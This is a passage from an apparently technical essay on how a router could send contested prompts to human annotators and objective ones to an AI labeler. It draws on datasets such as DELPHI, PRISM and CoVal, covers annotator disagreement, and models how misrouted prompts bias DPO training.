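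The third filter comes from DELPHI, the dataset of Quora questions. Sun and colleagues had gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, an early version of GPT-3.5, give each of 483,007 questions a controversy score from 1 (least controversial) to 5 (most controversial) and a topic from a fixed list. About 15% of the questions scored 4 or 5. For another 3.3%, the model returned nothing usable. A router would need a rule for such cases, preferably sending them to people.

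DELPHI's filter is the only one of the three that worked from the user's question alone, as a router would have to. It is also the only one whose developers had people label a large sample that included questions the model had scored low.

### How DELPHI's scores compared with people's judgments

More than 90% of the questions initially seemed uncontroversial, so a random sample would have wasted most of the annotators' time. Sun and colleagues instead sampled about a third of the questions the model scored 4 or 5 and only 1–2% of the others, 29,201 in all. They assigned each question to five annotators, who saw the model's topic but not its score and rated the question from 1 to 5 on the emotion and opinion scales. The 2,281 questions (7.8%) that averaged at least 4.0 on both scales counted as highly controversial.

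The first four columns below come from the paper. The last two are calculated from them, and the estimates assume that the sampled questions are typical of all questions with the same score.

| Model's score | All questions | Sampled | Highly controversial | Share of sample | Estimate for all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82,616 | 1,395 | 17 | 1.2% | 1,000 |
| 2 | 199,373 | 1,595 | 11 | 0.7% | 1,400 |
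| 3 | 112,713 | 1,782 | 56 | 3.1% | 3,500 |
| 4 | 51,633 | 17,509 | 1,366 | 7.8% | 4,000 |
| 5 | 20,646 | 6,920 | 831 | 12.0% | 2,500 |

If a router sent every question that scored 4 or 5 to people, its precision (the share of flagged questions that people also flagged) would be 9.0%, because annotators judged 2,197 of the 24,429 such questions in the sample highly controversial. Even among questions with the top score, seven out of eight fell short of the human threshold.

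The low scores matter more for choosing a labeler. The router would catch about 52% of the highly controversial questions in the full set, or between 47% and 59% after allowing for sampling error. The figure is 96% in the sample, where only 84 of the 2,281 highly controversial questions scored 1, 2 or 3, because the sample includes a smaller share of the low-scoring questions. Each sampled question with a score of 2 represents 125 questions in the full set, so the 11 that people judged highly controversial represent about 1,400. After the same adjustment for every score, the full set contains about 12,400 highly controversial questions, of which 6,500 scored 4 or 5.

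Lowering the cutoff to 3 would catch about 81%, but the router would send 38% of all questions to people instead of 15%. With five labels per question at $1.30 each, the cost of labeling one pair per question would rise from about $470,000 to $1.2 million. About 95% of the flagged questions would still fall short of the human threshold.

The human threshold also requires strong emotion, which matters less for choosing a labeler. Some of the model's apparent false positives are therefore prompts that a router should flag. The low-scoring questions may also include many that divide people without upsetting them, so the true share of contested prompts that the model flagged could be higher or lower than 52%. Sun and colleagues published both averages for every annotated question, so a developer could redo the calculation with the opinion scale alone.

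The annotators also often disagreed with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is read like kappa, was about 0.35 on both scales. Averaging five people's ratings reduces the noise. If alpha is treated as the reliability of a single annotator, the standard formula gives a reliability of about 0.73 for the average (5 × 0.35 / (1 + 4 × 0.35)). Some questions must still have landed on the wrong side of 4.0 by chance. This matters most in the low-scoring groups, where one question that crosses 4.0 by chance adds 60 or 125 questions to the estimate of what the model missed.

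Quora's data allowed a second check because it includes differently worded questions that people had marked as duplicates. In the annotated sample, 3,160 questions had an annotated duplicate. The average ratings of the two versions differed by less than one point in 85% of cases for emotion and 87% for opinion, so the averages were fairly stable despite the low alpha. GPT-3.5 gave both versions the same score in 72% of cases. When its scores differed, a router using them could send one wording to people and the other to the AI labeler.

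DELPHI provides little information about prompts that raise safety concerns. Sun and colleagues used the same model to screen the sampled questions for violence, self-harm, sexual content and similar subjects, both to protect the annotators and because they considered harmfulness separate from controversy. The screen flagged 11.4% of the questions. Yet annotators of preference pairs also disagree about whether an assistant should comply with a risky request.

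### Tests of newer models

A current model would probably do better than GPT-3.5, but no published study appears to have repeated DELPHI's scoring with one. The closest recent test is in *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), which studies how people rely on language models for subjective personal questions. The study used Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort user prompts into eight roles that a language model could play in answering such questions, or into a "not applicable" category. The instructions included a definition and examples for each role.

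Two experts independently classified 219 of the prompts, and each agreed with Gemini at a kappa above 0.65, which is usually considered substantial agreement. Other models tested reached 0.66 to 0.70. One expert then read 100 more prompts, chosen at random from those labeled "not applicable", and confirmed the label for 98 of them.

A router needs this last kind of check because its misses end up among the prompts that people never see. Two errors in 100 is a good result, but the sample is small enough that the true rate could be as high as 7%. The category also leaves out some contested prompts. Creative writing, for example, counts as "not applicable", although people's tastes in poems and recipes differ. The result shows that a recent model can recognize a carefully defined type of subjective question, but people may still disagree about prompts outside that type.

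Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 2,941 debatable questions for *DebateQA*, many of them from DELPHI's 2,281, and checked whether the replies of 12 models acknowledged that the question was open to debate. The models, which date from 2024 or earlier, generally did this well. But the dataset contains no uncontroversial questions, so a model that added "people disagree about this" to every reply would get a perfect score, and the test can't show how many ordinary prompts a router would send to annotators by mistake.

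The dataset also puts value-contested and objective questions in the same category. "Does Donald Trump have a terrible character?" depends heavily on values. One viewpoint shown for "How do crop circles form?" is that extraterrestrials made them, but the question is objective by the definition used here, regardless of how many people believe that.

A language model can also rate subjectivity on a scale instead of answering yes or no. In a trial of only eight texts in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), several models rated each text from 0 (very objective) to 100 (very subjective), and their scores differed from people's by 1 to 18 points. The instructions for GPT-5 include a warning that a subjective text need not be emotional, which would also help with contested prompts that are worded unemotionally.

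### How wording changes the errors

The instructions a developer writes can matter as much as the choice of model. *CEA-LIST at CheckThat! 2025* tested many ways of asking GPT-4o-mini whether sentences from news articles were subjective. In the table, recall is the share of subjective sentences the model found, and the last column averages the F1 scores for the subjective and objective classes.

| Instructions | Precision | Recall | Average F1 |
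|---|---|---|---|
| Short, generic prompt | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Detailed prompt based on the annotation guidelines | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Detailed prompt with six random examples | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| "Is the sentence subjective?" (yes or no) | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Neutral labels, category 1 or category 2 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Two models argue opposite sides and a third decides | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.77 |

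The yes/no question and the neutral labels have almost the same F1 score, but the yes/no question missed 30% of the subjective sentences, compared with 53% for the neutral labels. The yes/no question is clearly better for a router, because a miss does more harm than a false alarm. Adding the detailed guidelines raised the F1 score but lowered recall, which is also the wrong choice for a router.

These results come from news sentences and a small model from 2024, so the exact figures won't apply to prompts. The pattern probably will, since the developer of any such filter has to decide which kind of error to accept.

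The prompt's wording also determines what the model selects. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) used GPT-5 to pick out news articles that might cause public controversy, extract the question people would argue about, and rate its intensity from 1 to 5. The prompt attributes the controversy to readers having different levels of information. That suited a study of how groups of models share facts, but a developer choosing a labeler wants almost the reverse, because a disagreement that disappears once everyone knows the same facts isn't about values.

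### Where topic lists fail

A topic list is easier to inspect than a language model's judgment because anyone can read through a hundred topics and argue about what is missing. *MillStone* (2025), a benchmark of how models respond to opposing arguments, uses an existing list, the 107 debates on Encyclopedia Britannica's ProCon site, such as "Is a vegetarian diet better for us and society?"

A router that matched prompts to this list would probably flag "How much iron is in a cup of lentils?" and "Give me a vegetarian chili recipe" if it treated vegetarian diets as the topic. Anyone can look up the answer to the iron question, and people will disagree about the recipes' taste, not the ethics of eating meat. Flagging too many prompts only costs money, though it may cost a lot if a list covers common subjects such as food, health or religion.

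A topic list's more damaging error is to miss a contested prompt, which happens when people disagree about something few would consider sensitive. *ControversialQA* (Wang, Zhu and Yang, 2023) collects Reddit answers that drew many upvotes and many downvotes. One answer to a question about unwanted Christmas presents was "gift cards", which some readers like for the freedom to choose and others resent because they have to spend the money in a particular shop. Another answer complained that the fourth season of *Breaking Bad* was slow and boring. Few lists of sensitive topics would include Christmas presents or television series, so an AI labeler would decide alone which opinion to reward.

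Every topic list is also specific to a country or region. *MillStone* explicitly covers debates in US society, and DELPHI's annotators estimated opinion in the "Western world". *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) instead has separate lists of controversial and uncontroversial topics for different countries and languages. Its English list for the United States treats euthanasia as controversial and national parks as uncontroversial, but national parks could well be controversial in a country where a new park would displace people from their land.

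Testing how items are matched to topics doesn't correct errors in the topic list. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026), a study of community-based moderation, labeled topics as controversial or not in advance, using domain knowledge and earlier literature, and then assigned notes to the topics. It repeated the assignment with two other procedures based on language models to see whether its results depended on the procedure. If the list wrongly labels a topic uncontroversial, every procedure that correctly assigns a note to that topic will still give the note the wrong label.

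A topic list is still useful alongside a prompted classifier. A router could send a prompt to the AI labeler only if it matches no listed topic and the classifier labels it objective. This would catch more contested prompts than either method alone, but it would also flag more objective prompts by mistake. Both methods may miss the gift cards, though a classifier prompted to check for preference has a better chance of catching them than a list.

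### Controversy inferred from votes

Instead of guessing what people argue about, a developer can look for places where they have already argued. Reddit publishes the formula it uses to sort answers by controversy, and Wang and colleagues used it to find the most controversial answer to each of 9,952 questions:

controversy = (upvotes + downvotes)^balance

Balance is the smaller vote count divided by the larger one. An answer with 100 upvotes and 100 downvotes has a balance of 1 and scores 200. With 150 upvotes and 50 downvotes, the total is the same but the balance is one third, and the score drops to about 6. An answer with 1,000 upvotes and 500 downvotes scores about 39, slightly less than an answer with 20 upvotes and 20 downvotes.

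The formula therefore scores an almost even split far higher than a large dissenting minority. This suits a page that shows readers the liveliest arguments. For choosing annotators, the answer with 500 downvotes out of 1,500 votes is at least as important, because a third of the voters rejected it.

A simpler rule uses only the majority's share of the vote. *SOLAR* (2025) studies a Reddit community in which people describe a personal conflict and readers judge who was in the wrong. It counts a situation as controversial if the majority judgment had less than 70% of the vote. A 70–30 split scores 0.84 on the contention scale of Dori-Hacohen and colleagues, so this threshold is also high, and a situation in which one reader in four dissents doesn't count as controversial.

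Votes have an advantage over lists and prompted classifiers because they record what people did, and they can pick up quarrels over gift cards. They also pick up things unrelated to values. One controversial answer in *ControversialQA* claimed that the attacks of 11 September 2001 were an inside job. Wang and colleagues note that many such theories have been disproved, although some people still believe them. Readers may also downvote an answer because it is rude or off topic, and the vote count doesn't show their reasons.

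Wang and colleagues found no strong correlation between how controversial an answer was and its sentiment, whether models or three human experts labeled the sentiment. A router that looked for angry or offensive language would therefore miss many of the disputes that show up in the votes.

Votes also reflect the community that cast them. When the researchers trained a detector on answers from the general forum r/AskReddit, its F1 score was 74.8 there, 70.0 on r/AskMen and 66.5 on r/AskWomen. Half of the answers were controversial, so a detector that called every answer controversial would score 66.7. The trained detector may have done no better than that on r/AskWomen, where votes from r/AskReddit predicted poorly which answers would be controversial.

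Finally, the votes are on answers, but a router has to classify prompts. A developer could measure how contested a question is by the share of its answers that divided voters. This would be better than calling a question contested if at least one answer divided them, because almost any popular question has such an answer.

### Controversy inferred from Wikipedia

Wikipedia offers several signals of controversy, including its editors' list of articles that they constantly rewrite in circles or that have caused edit wars. Sun and colleagues describe earlier research that used this list. An edit war is real behaviour, like a vote, but a few determined editors can start one over a subject that most readers have no opinion about.

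*Identifying Constructive Conflict in Online Discussions through Controversial yet Toxicity Resilient Posts* (2025) trained a model on human ratings of 3,561 Wikipedia topics. At least ten annotators per topic judged whether people would be likely to argue about it, with moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.53). They rated "Feminism" and "Pornography" as controversial, "Snow leopard" and "theater" as uncontroversial, and the "1956 Winter Olympics" as in between. The trained model then scored Reddit posts, and its scores varied from post to post in ways that topic alone would not explain. A list of rated topics can therefore be used to train a classifier that makes finer distinctions than the list itself.

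"Copyright" is also among the uncontroversial topics, but *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025), another source built from Wikipedia, includes intellectual property among its areas of public debate. An annotator who sees the title "copyright" may think of a dry legal subject, whereas *VAL-Bench* is built from sections of articles that describe particular disputes.

Gupta, O'Shea and Barez searched English Wikipedia for section headings such as "Criticism" and "Scandals". They then had an open model, Gemma-3-27B, rate each issue from 1 to 5 for relevance to society, and used the ratings to remove sections that didn't describe a real division. About 95% of the remaining issues are rated 3 or 4. They range from the quality of remastered films and a tax exemption for the Indian Grand Prix to sweatshops in Bangladesh, and a quarter of them concern politics.

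The headings cover much more than a list of 107 American debates, but they are a loose sign of contested values. A "Criticism" section shows that somebody complained, and a scandal may have almost no defenders. Few people would argue in favour of doping in baseball, which is one of the examples. Relevance to society doesn't measure division either, because an issue can matter to everyone and still have only one respectable side.

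Unlike votes and topic lists, *VAL-Bench* provides, for each issue, two prompts that ask for opposite positions, for example that sweatshops harm workers and that they are a necessary stage of economic development. Gemma wrote the prompts, and the researchers used the 114,745 pairs to test whether models contradict themselves. A developer could use the same method to generate candidate responses from both sides of a dispute.

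## Collecting and keeping several people's judgments

A classifier, a topic list or a count of upvotes gives only indirect evidence of how annotators would react to a pair of responses they haven't seen. A developer can also show the pair to several people and keep every answer. This costs far more, and the answers describe only the people who gave them, but it can uncover disputes that nobody thought to list.

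### What perspectivist annotation keeps

In perspectivist annotation, researchers collect several people's judgments of an item and keep them separate instead of merging them into one label. Xu and Jurgens trace the idea to a 2015 article by Aroyo and Welty, who questioned whether crowdsourced annotation has a single true answer, and they credit Cabitza and colleagues with formalising it in 2023. The older approach treats votes as noisy readings of one hidden answer. Dawid and Skene's classic 1979 statistical procedure jointly estimates the hidden answers and each annotator's error rate.

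Suppose five people judge many pairs of replies to prompts like "I'm struggling with a loss". Four prefer secular replies, and the fifth picks a reply that affirms faith whenever there is one. Dawid and Skene's procedure would estimate a high error rate for the fifth person and give that person's votes less weight. A perspectivist analysis would treat the same votes as a consistent minority preference.

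The simplest way to store the judgments is a table with a row for each text and a column for each annotator. Most cells are empty because each annotator judges only some of the texts. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, converted 46 datasets to this form. For preference pairs, each filled cell would hold the annotator's choice and perhaps its strength. The annotator's ID matters as much as the vote, because without it a developer who sees 3–2 splits on two pairs can't tell whether the same two people dissented both times.

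Keeping each annotator's vote doesn't help much if the instructions have already removed the disagreement. A descriptive task asks annotators for their own view, while a prescriptive task trains them to apply a written rule. If the rule is "prefer the reply that stays neutral about religion", an annotator who would rather read a faith-affirming reply will still pick the neutral one. Five identical votes then show that the rule is clear, but they don't show what the five people prefer. When Nakamura and colleagues tightened the rules for one political science study, agreement more than doubled without any change in the annotators' political views.

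Prescriptive labels are still the right choice when the developer wants to apply a set rule, for example to check whether a reply breaks a company policy. But a developer can't use them to identify contested prompts.

### How many annotators it takes

Suppose a share p of the population holds a certain view, and a developer draws n annotators at random. The chance that one annotator doesn't hold the view is 1 − p, and the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^n. So:

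chance that at least one annotator holds the view = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Share of people with the view | 3 annotators | 5 annotators | 20 annotators | Annotators needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 23% | 64% | 59 |
| 10% | 27% | 41% | 88% | 29 |
| 20% | 49% | 67% | 99% | 14 |
| 30% | 66% | 83% | 99.9% | 9 |

MultiPref has four annotators per pair and HelpSteer2 has three to five. If 10% of the population would judge a pair differently from everyone else, a group of four annotators has a 34% chance of including at least one of them. A unanimous pair in these datasets may therefore be contested, and a predictor trained on such pairs will learn to classify them as agreed.

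A single dissenting vote is weak evidence too. Suppose nobody holds a minority view, but each annotator picks the wrong response by accident 10% of the time. The same formula gives a 41% chance of at least one stray vote among five. Requiring two dissenting votes lowers the chance of a false alarm to 8%, but it also lowers the chance of detecting a real 10% minority to 8%, and a 30% minority from 83% to 47%. With five votes per item, a developer can find large minorities fairly often but will usually miss small ones.

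The formula also holds only if the annotators are a random sample of the people the assistant serves. Collecting more votes from a skewed pool, such as the mostly experienced programmers, doesn't correct the skew.

Having only three to five labels per item is less limiting across a whole dataset than for a single item. Suppose ten similar prompts get five labels each. If 50 different people each label one prompt, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one of them holds a view shared by 10% of people. If the same five people label all ten prompts, the chance stays at 41%, since their views don't change between prompts. A developer who can afford only a few labels per item should therefore spread similar prompts over different annotators.

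### PRISM: many people, each with their own prompt

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, collected feedback on subjects where they expected people to disagree. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries, including samples that roughly matched the British and American censuses. Each participant filled in a survey about their background, their values and what they wanted from AI. The researchers then asked each of them to hold six conversations with language models, two of each kind:

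- unguided: talk about anything
- values-guided: talk about something important to you or that represents your values
- controversy-guided: talk about something on which people in your community, culture or country would disagree

Up to four models from a pool of 21 replied to the participant's opening message. The participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The interface recorded the position as a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that participants wouldn't anchor on their earlier scores. The conversation then continued with the highest-scoring model. Participants had no guidelines on what makes a reply good, which makes PRISM a strongly descriptive collection. The public data links each of the 68,371 scored replies to the survey profile of the participant who scored it.

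Most survey participants considered it important that a model is factual, fluent and helpful, with average ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100. They disagreed more about the importance of alignment with values, which had an average rating of 54 and a wide spread that roughly followed a bell curve. This disagreement is about how much values should matter, which is separate from any disagreement about which values a model should follow.

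Demographics explained little of what people chose to talk about. Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening messages into 22 topics and tested whether age, gender, birthplace, ethnicity or religion predicted each topic. About 11% of the associations were statistically significant. For example, participants from almost every other region raised abortion less often than Americans did. But on average the models explained only 3% of the variation in whether a conversation fell into a given topic, even though they also included the type of conversation as a predictor. If a developer recruits a balanced panel, the demographic categories are unlikely to account for most of the differences.

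The unguided conversations were meant to be a neutral baseline, but some of them reached contested matters. One opens with "do you think that Jesus is real?", and Kirk and colleagues warn that the kind of conversation doesn't map perfectly onto how subjective it is. Treating all unguided conversations as objective would send questions like this one to the AI labeler. The label records only the instruction that the participant chose, so someone would have to classify the opening messages to find out how often unguided conversations became contested. Participants also chose the unguided option more often than the researchers had asked. In the cleaned subset that *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) analyses, 2,876 of 7,463 conversations are unguided, or 39% instead of a third.

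Contested prompts are also hard to identify in PRISM. Participants wrote their own messages, so usually only one person rated any given reply, and one rating can't show whether others would have disagreed. The data show that people raise different subjects and want different things, but a developer can compare two people's scores for the same reply only where both happened to write the same message.

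Storing the participants' own words has let other researchers use the data to study new questions. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed 1,500 of the open-ended responses for *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, which they could not have done with only a record of which model outputs participants preferred.

### CoVal: reasons as well as choices

For *CoVal*, published by OpenAI, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) recruited about 1,000 participants from 19 countries. They showed each participant up to 20 synthetic prompts, with many people seeing the same prompts, and asked for reasons for their judgments. The prompts came from scenarios built around the parts of OpenAI's behaviour guidelines that could plausibly be considered subjective, such as being empathetic or presenting perspectives from across a spectrum of opinion.

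For each prompt, the participant ranked four responses. To give participants real alternatives, the researchers had asked a model for different points of view on the ideal answer and then generated responses to fit them. After ranking the responses, the participant rated six criteria for a good response from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add and rate their own. Language models removed unusable entries such as "Yes" and "+1", leaving 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

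An average of about 17 people judged each prompt. A view held by 10% of people has an 83% chance of appearing at least once among 17 judges, about twice its chance among five.

The criteria show disagreements that a vote between two responses would hide. A filter for verifiable answers might well classify the prompt "economic advantages of polygyny in rural senegal" as a factual request. But one of the participants' criteria is to cover only the economic advantages and leave out moral or religious commentary, another is to include the relevant Islamic context, and another is to point out patriarchal power dynamics. All of these have positive ratings, so none looks disputed on its own, and the conflict appears only when one tries to write a response that meets them all.

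Hitzig and colleagues released the data in two versions. CoVal-full keeps every usable criterion, including those that conflict, while CoVal-core keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. They say the core version often reflects the dominant perspectives among participants. Like majority voting, it can therefore leave out minority views, but developers can go back to the full version.

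Their scoring rule for CoVal-full also shows how easily a summary can lose disagreement. A response earns points for each criterion it meets:

points = average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

If 16 people give a criterion an average rating of 5, it is worth 5 × 2 = 10 points. A criterion that one participant wrote and rated 10 is also worth 10 points, so one person's strong opinion can count as much as moderate approval from 16 people. If eight people rate a criterion 10 and eight rate it −10, the average is 0, so the most divisive criterion possible affects the score no more than one that nobody cares about. The individual ratings still distinguish the two, so a developer looking for contested prompts should use the spread of the ratings and ignore the score.

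To test the scores, Hitzig and colleagues recruited 982 people and gave each of them up to 20 prompts from a subset of 140. For each prompt, the participant ranked the crowd's favourite response from the first study and two rewritten versions of it. Individuals preferred the response with the higher score a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the combined ranking of everyone who had judged the prompt for about 75% of pairs. Part of the gap between the two figures is noise, which a combined ranking averages out, and part is presumably that some people wanted something different from the crowd. The differences between the responses may also have been small, since two were rewrites of the third.

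CoVal doesn't show how common contested prompts are, because the researchers chose only value-sensitive prompts. It also can't show how widely people share the criteria that participants wrote themselves, since nobody else rated those criteria. It mainly helps a developer explain a split among annotators after finding one. If annotators disagree about whether a response should take a side, the developer can generate one response that does and one that doesn't.

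### Where to spend extra labels

At the $1.30 per label that Banerjee and colleagues estimated, collecting 20 labels on each of 100,000 pairs costs $2.6 million, which few developers will pay. A pilot panel, in which 20 people judge one pair for each of 1,000 sampled prompts, costs $26,000. The developer then assumes that new prompts will divide people about as much as the most similar prompts in the pilot.

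How well a pilot result applies to new prompts depends on what counts as similar. Kirk and colleagues grouped PRISM's opening messages by their embeddings, and about 30% of the messages fitted none of the 22 topics. A developer would learn little about such prompts from a pilot, so they should go to people. The topics are also broad. The one on abortion includes both "What are the arguments for abortion." and "is abortion bad", which may divide people to very different degrees. The researchers also formed much tighter groups of nearly identical messages. A developer could extend a pilot result within such a group with more confidence, but each group would cover fewer new prompts.

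Another design chooses items for extra labels one batch at a time. In *Which Examples Should be Multiply Annotated?* (2023), Baumler, Sotnikova and Daumé compare how unsure the model is with how divided the annotators are. They measure both as entropy, which is 0 when all the probability is on one answer and 1 when two answers are equally likely. Their method requests more labels where the two entropies differ most.

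| Pair | Model's prediction | Annotators' split | Model's entropy | Annotators' entropy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell my sister I dislike her fiancé? | 60–40 | 60–40 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 |
| Boiling point of water | 60–40 | 99–1 | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| Affirm faith after a loss? | 95–5 | 60–40 | 0.29 | 0.97 | 0.68 |

These invented numbers illustrate why the method differs from ordinary active learning, which requests labels wherever the model is least certain. Ordinary active learning would request as many labels for the sister pair as for the boiling point pair, although the model's uncertainty about the sister pair is justified. It would also skip the faith pair, where the model is confident but people are divided. That pair is the most useful of the three for a developer who wants to find contested prompts that an AI labeler would treat as settled.

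A pair's annotator entropy is unknown until people have labeled it, so Baumler and colleagues train a second model to predict it, using a small set of items with several labels each. A pilot panel could supply that set. Baumler and colleagues designed the method for tasks such as detecting hate speech. The second model could predict poorly on assistant prompts, since the small models that Ni and colleagues trained on HelpSteer2 predicted disagreement no better than chance.

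### Whose judgments models predict well

A developer with the votes in a table might train a model to fill in the empty cells by predicting how each annotator would have judged the items they never saw. Lowmanstone and colleagues tested this on 46 datasets of English texts rated for things like politeness, emotion and hate speech. They hid 5% of the ratings in each dataset, predicted them with 15 algorithms, and looked at which annotators' ratings the algorithms predicted worst.

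For each annotator, Lowmanstone and colleagues calculated the share of other people who rated the same text differently, then averaged it over all the texts the annotator had rated. If someone rates a comment 4 and three of the four other annotators choose something else, the figure for that comment is 0.75. The prediction error was the squared error divided by the square of the rating scale's range, which makes it comparable across datasets.

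The algorithms' squared error was 0.025 higher (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033) for an annotator who disagreed with the others by one standard deviation more. On a scale from 0 to 100, this adds 250 to the squared error, so if the algorithms are typically 20 points off for an average annotator, they would be about 25 points off for this one. Leaving out any one family of algorithms didn't change the pattern.

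The number of ratings a person had contributed made no significant difference, though the researchers had expected algorithms to do worse for people who had rated little. The main result probably arises because these algorithms learn about each person partly from others who rate similarly, and few people rate like someone with an unusual outlook. But the result is a correlation, and nobody tested what happens when a dissenter supplies more ratings.

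If a developer fills the table's empty cells with predicted votes, people may look more alike than they are, and the errors will be largest for the people whose dissent the table is meant to record. Predicted votes can help decide which items to show to more people, but a router shouldn't classify a pair as uncontested because of them. None of the 46 datasets consists of preference pairs, so the size of the effect on such pairs is unknown.

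Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that dataset creators who want accurate predictions should write guidelines that increase agreement. The advice suits that goal, but a developer looking for contested prompts should be wary of it, because the guidelines may make people predictable by telling them what to answer.

Another explanation for part of the result is that some annotators disagree with others because they aren't paying attention, and no algorithm can predict careless clicks.

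### Whether the disagreement is only carelessness

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence for this worry in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. In PRISM, they found 683 pairs of scores that the same person had given to nearly identical prompts and replies. In 136 of these pairs (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, they found gaps this large in 36% of 673 pairs of similar prompts. Those prompts were less alike than those in PRISM, so some of the gaps were legitimate.

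Some raters were very inconsistent. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions to the same exchange, in which "Hello" received a polite greeting in return. Another gave the maximum harm rating to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, but rated a reworded version 0.

In PluriHarms, such errors didn't cancel out the way random errors mostly would over many annotators. The less consistent half of the annotators rated harm 13 points lower on average. Some of this link between inconsistency and lower ratings may come from the scale itself. Someone who rates nearly everything 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so a strict rater can look more careful than a lenient one. Even so, the developer's choice of whose votes to keep changes the labels. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent people, the majority's verdict on whether a prompt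 was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

Ghafouri and colleagues don't think that inattention explains most of it. The inconsistencies persisted among people who had passed attention checks and who rated clear-cut items consistently. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in consistency, which also means that a developer can't screen out inconsistent people in advance by their profile. And the errors depended on the content. The researchers classified the 44 PRISM cases in which the same person had scored exactly the same prompt and reply at least 15 points apart:

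| Type of inconsistency | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | 25 | The greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Opinion formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" scored 87 and 54 |
| Error in doing the task | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled opinion | 1 | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person scored 63 and 85 |

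All the inconsistent scores for generic content fell into the "no real opinion" row, while those for value-laden content were mostly opinions formed on the spot. The person who scored the Kanye reply may have seen it as balanced one day and evasive the next, both reasonable readings, so the scores are still weak evidence of what the person values. The table can't show how common each type is among all ratings, because the researchers selected only cases with a large gap between scores, and people are probably more likely to repeat a greeting than a question about insurrection.

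Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a vote cast without an opinion needs different treatment from a vote that depends on how the question was framed, and that one noise setting can't represent both. Statistical models that try to absorb the noise, for example by giving each annotator their own error rate, may therefore fall short. In the grief example, a model that infers carelessness from disagreement with the majority would also discount the one person who consistently wants a reply that affirms faith.

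Judging annotators by whether they agree with themselves is safer. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small subset of items, and Saravanan and colleagues' comparison of D_diff and D_same also requires repeats. Repeating 5% of 100,000 labels would cost $6,500. There is also no reason to expect careless votes to follow group lines, so if older and younger annotators reliably choose different winners, carelessness alone can't explain it. Written reasons also help identify careless votes. In CoVal, a reason like "+1" was easier to remove than a sentence about Islamic context. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that filtering by consistency produces a better reward model.

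Repeated items won't reveal that annotators understand the question differently. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, and both can be consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues count this as a measurement flaw that the developer should fix by improving the instructions. That seems right if the two people would agree once someone explained the word. But if one needs information from an assistant and the other needs comfort, the prompt is contested by the definition used here. Rewriting the instructions would then make their votes agree even though they still wanted different replies.

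## What happens when a contested prompt goes to an AI labeler

Larger panels, repeated questions and written reasons only help with prompts that reach annotators, and a miss never does.

### One missed prompt

A router would probably fail to flag the request to explain Schrödinger's cat as contested. If it treats technical explanations as objective, it would send the request to the AI labeler. The labeler compares a technical explanation with a simple one, and a typical labeling prompt requires it to answer A or B. If it picks the technical one, the developer adds that label to the training set.

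If the developer trains with DPO, the loss for one pair, in the notation of Xia and colleagues, is:

loss = −log logistic(β · z · (Δ − Δ_ref))

Δ is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the assistant gives the two responses, and Δ_ref is the same quantity for the reference model. The label enters only through z, which is +1 if the first response won and −1 if the second did. The formula does not include who chose the winner or how many people would agree. When training starts, the assistant is identical to the reference model, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is ln 2 for every pair. At first, training therefore pushes the assistant towards the technical explanation as strongly as towards 100 °C for the boiling point of water.

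One label in 100,000 changes very little, but routing errors add up when they push the labels in the same direction. Suppose 1,000 pairs each set a simple explanation against a technical one, 60% of people prefer the simple one, and the AI labeler picks the technical one 95% of the time. If one person labels each pair, about 400 labels favour the technical explanation. If the router catches 80% of the pairs but sends the other 200 to the AI labeler, the technical explanation gets about 320 labels from people and 190 from the AI labeler, or 510 in total. With β at 0.1 and a reference model that writes both kinds equally often, this raises the share of technical explanations the assistant gives from about 2% to about 60%, even though most people prefer the simple ones.

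Extra human votes dilute the effect if the developer keeps them separate. With five separate votes on each of the 800 caught pairs, the assistant gives the technical explanation about 5% of the time, compared with about 10% if the developer reduces each set of five to a majority label. Xia and colleagues warn that adding a few human labels to many AI labels doesn't generally correct the AI labels' bias and may reinforce it.

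Even if the router caught every prompt, the assistant would nearly always give the simple explanation. But the developer would have a record of the split and could, for example, train the assistant to ask how much physics the user knows.

### The leak across a whole pool

The same reasoning applies to a full training set. Suppose 20% of 100,000 prompts are contested, and the router catches 80% of them but also wrongly flags 10% of the objective prompts. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for a router of this kind.

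- Of the 20,000 contested prompts, 16,000 go to people and 4,000 go to the AI labeler.
- Of the 80,000 objective prompts, 8,000 go to people and 72,000 go to the AI labeler.

The AI labeler's pile contains 76,000 prompts, of which 4,000 are contested. The leak rate, meaning the share of that pile that is in fact contested, is 5.3%. In general, if b is the share of prompts that are contested, s the share of contested prompts that the router catches, and f the share of objective prompts that it wrongly flags:

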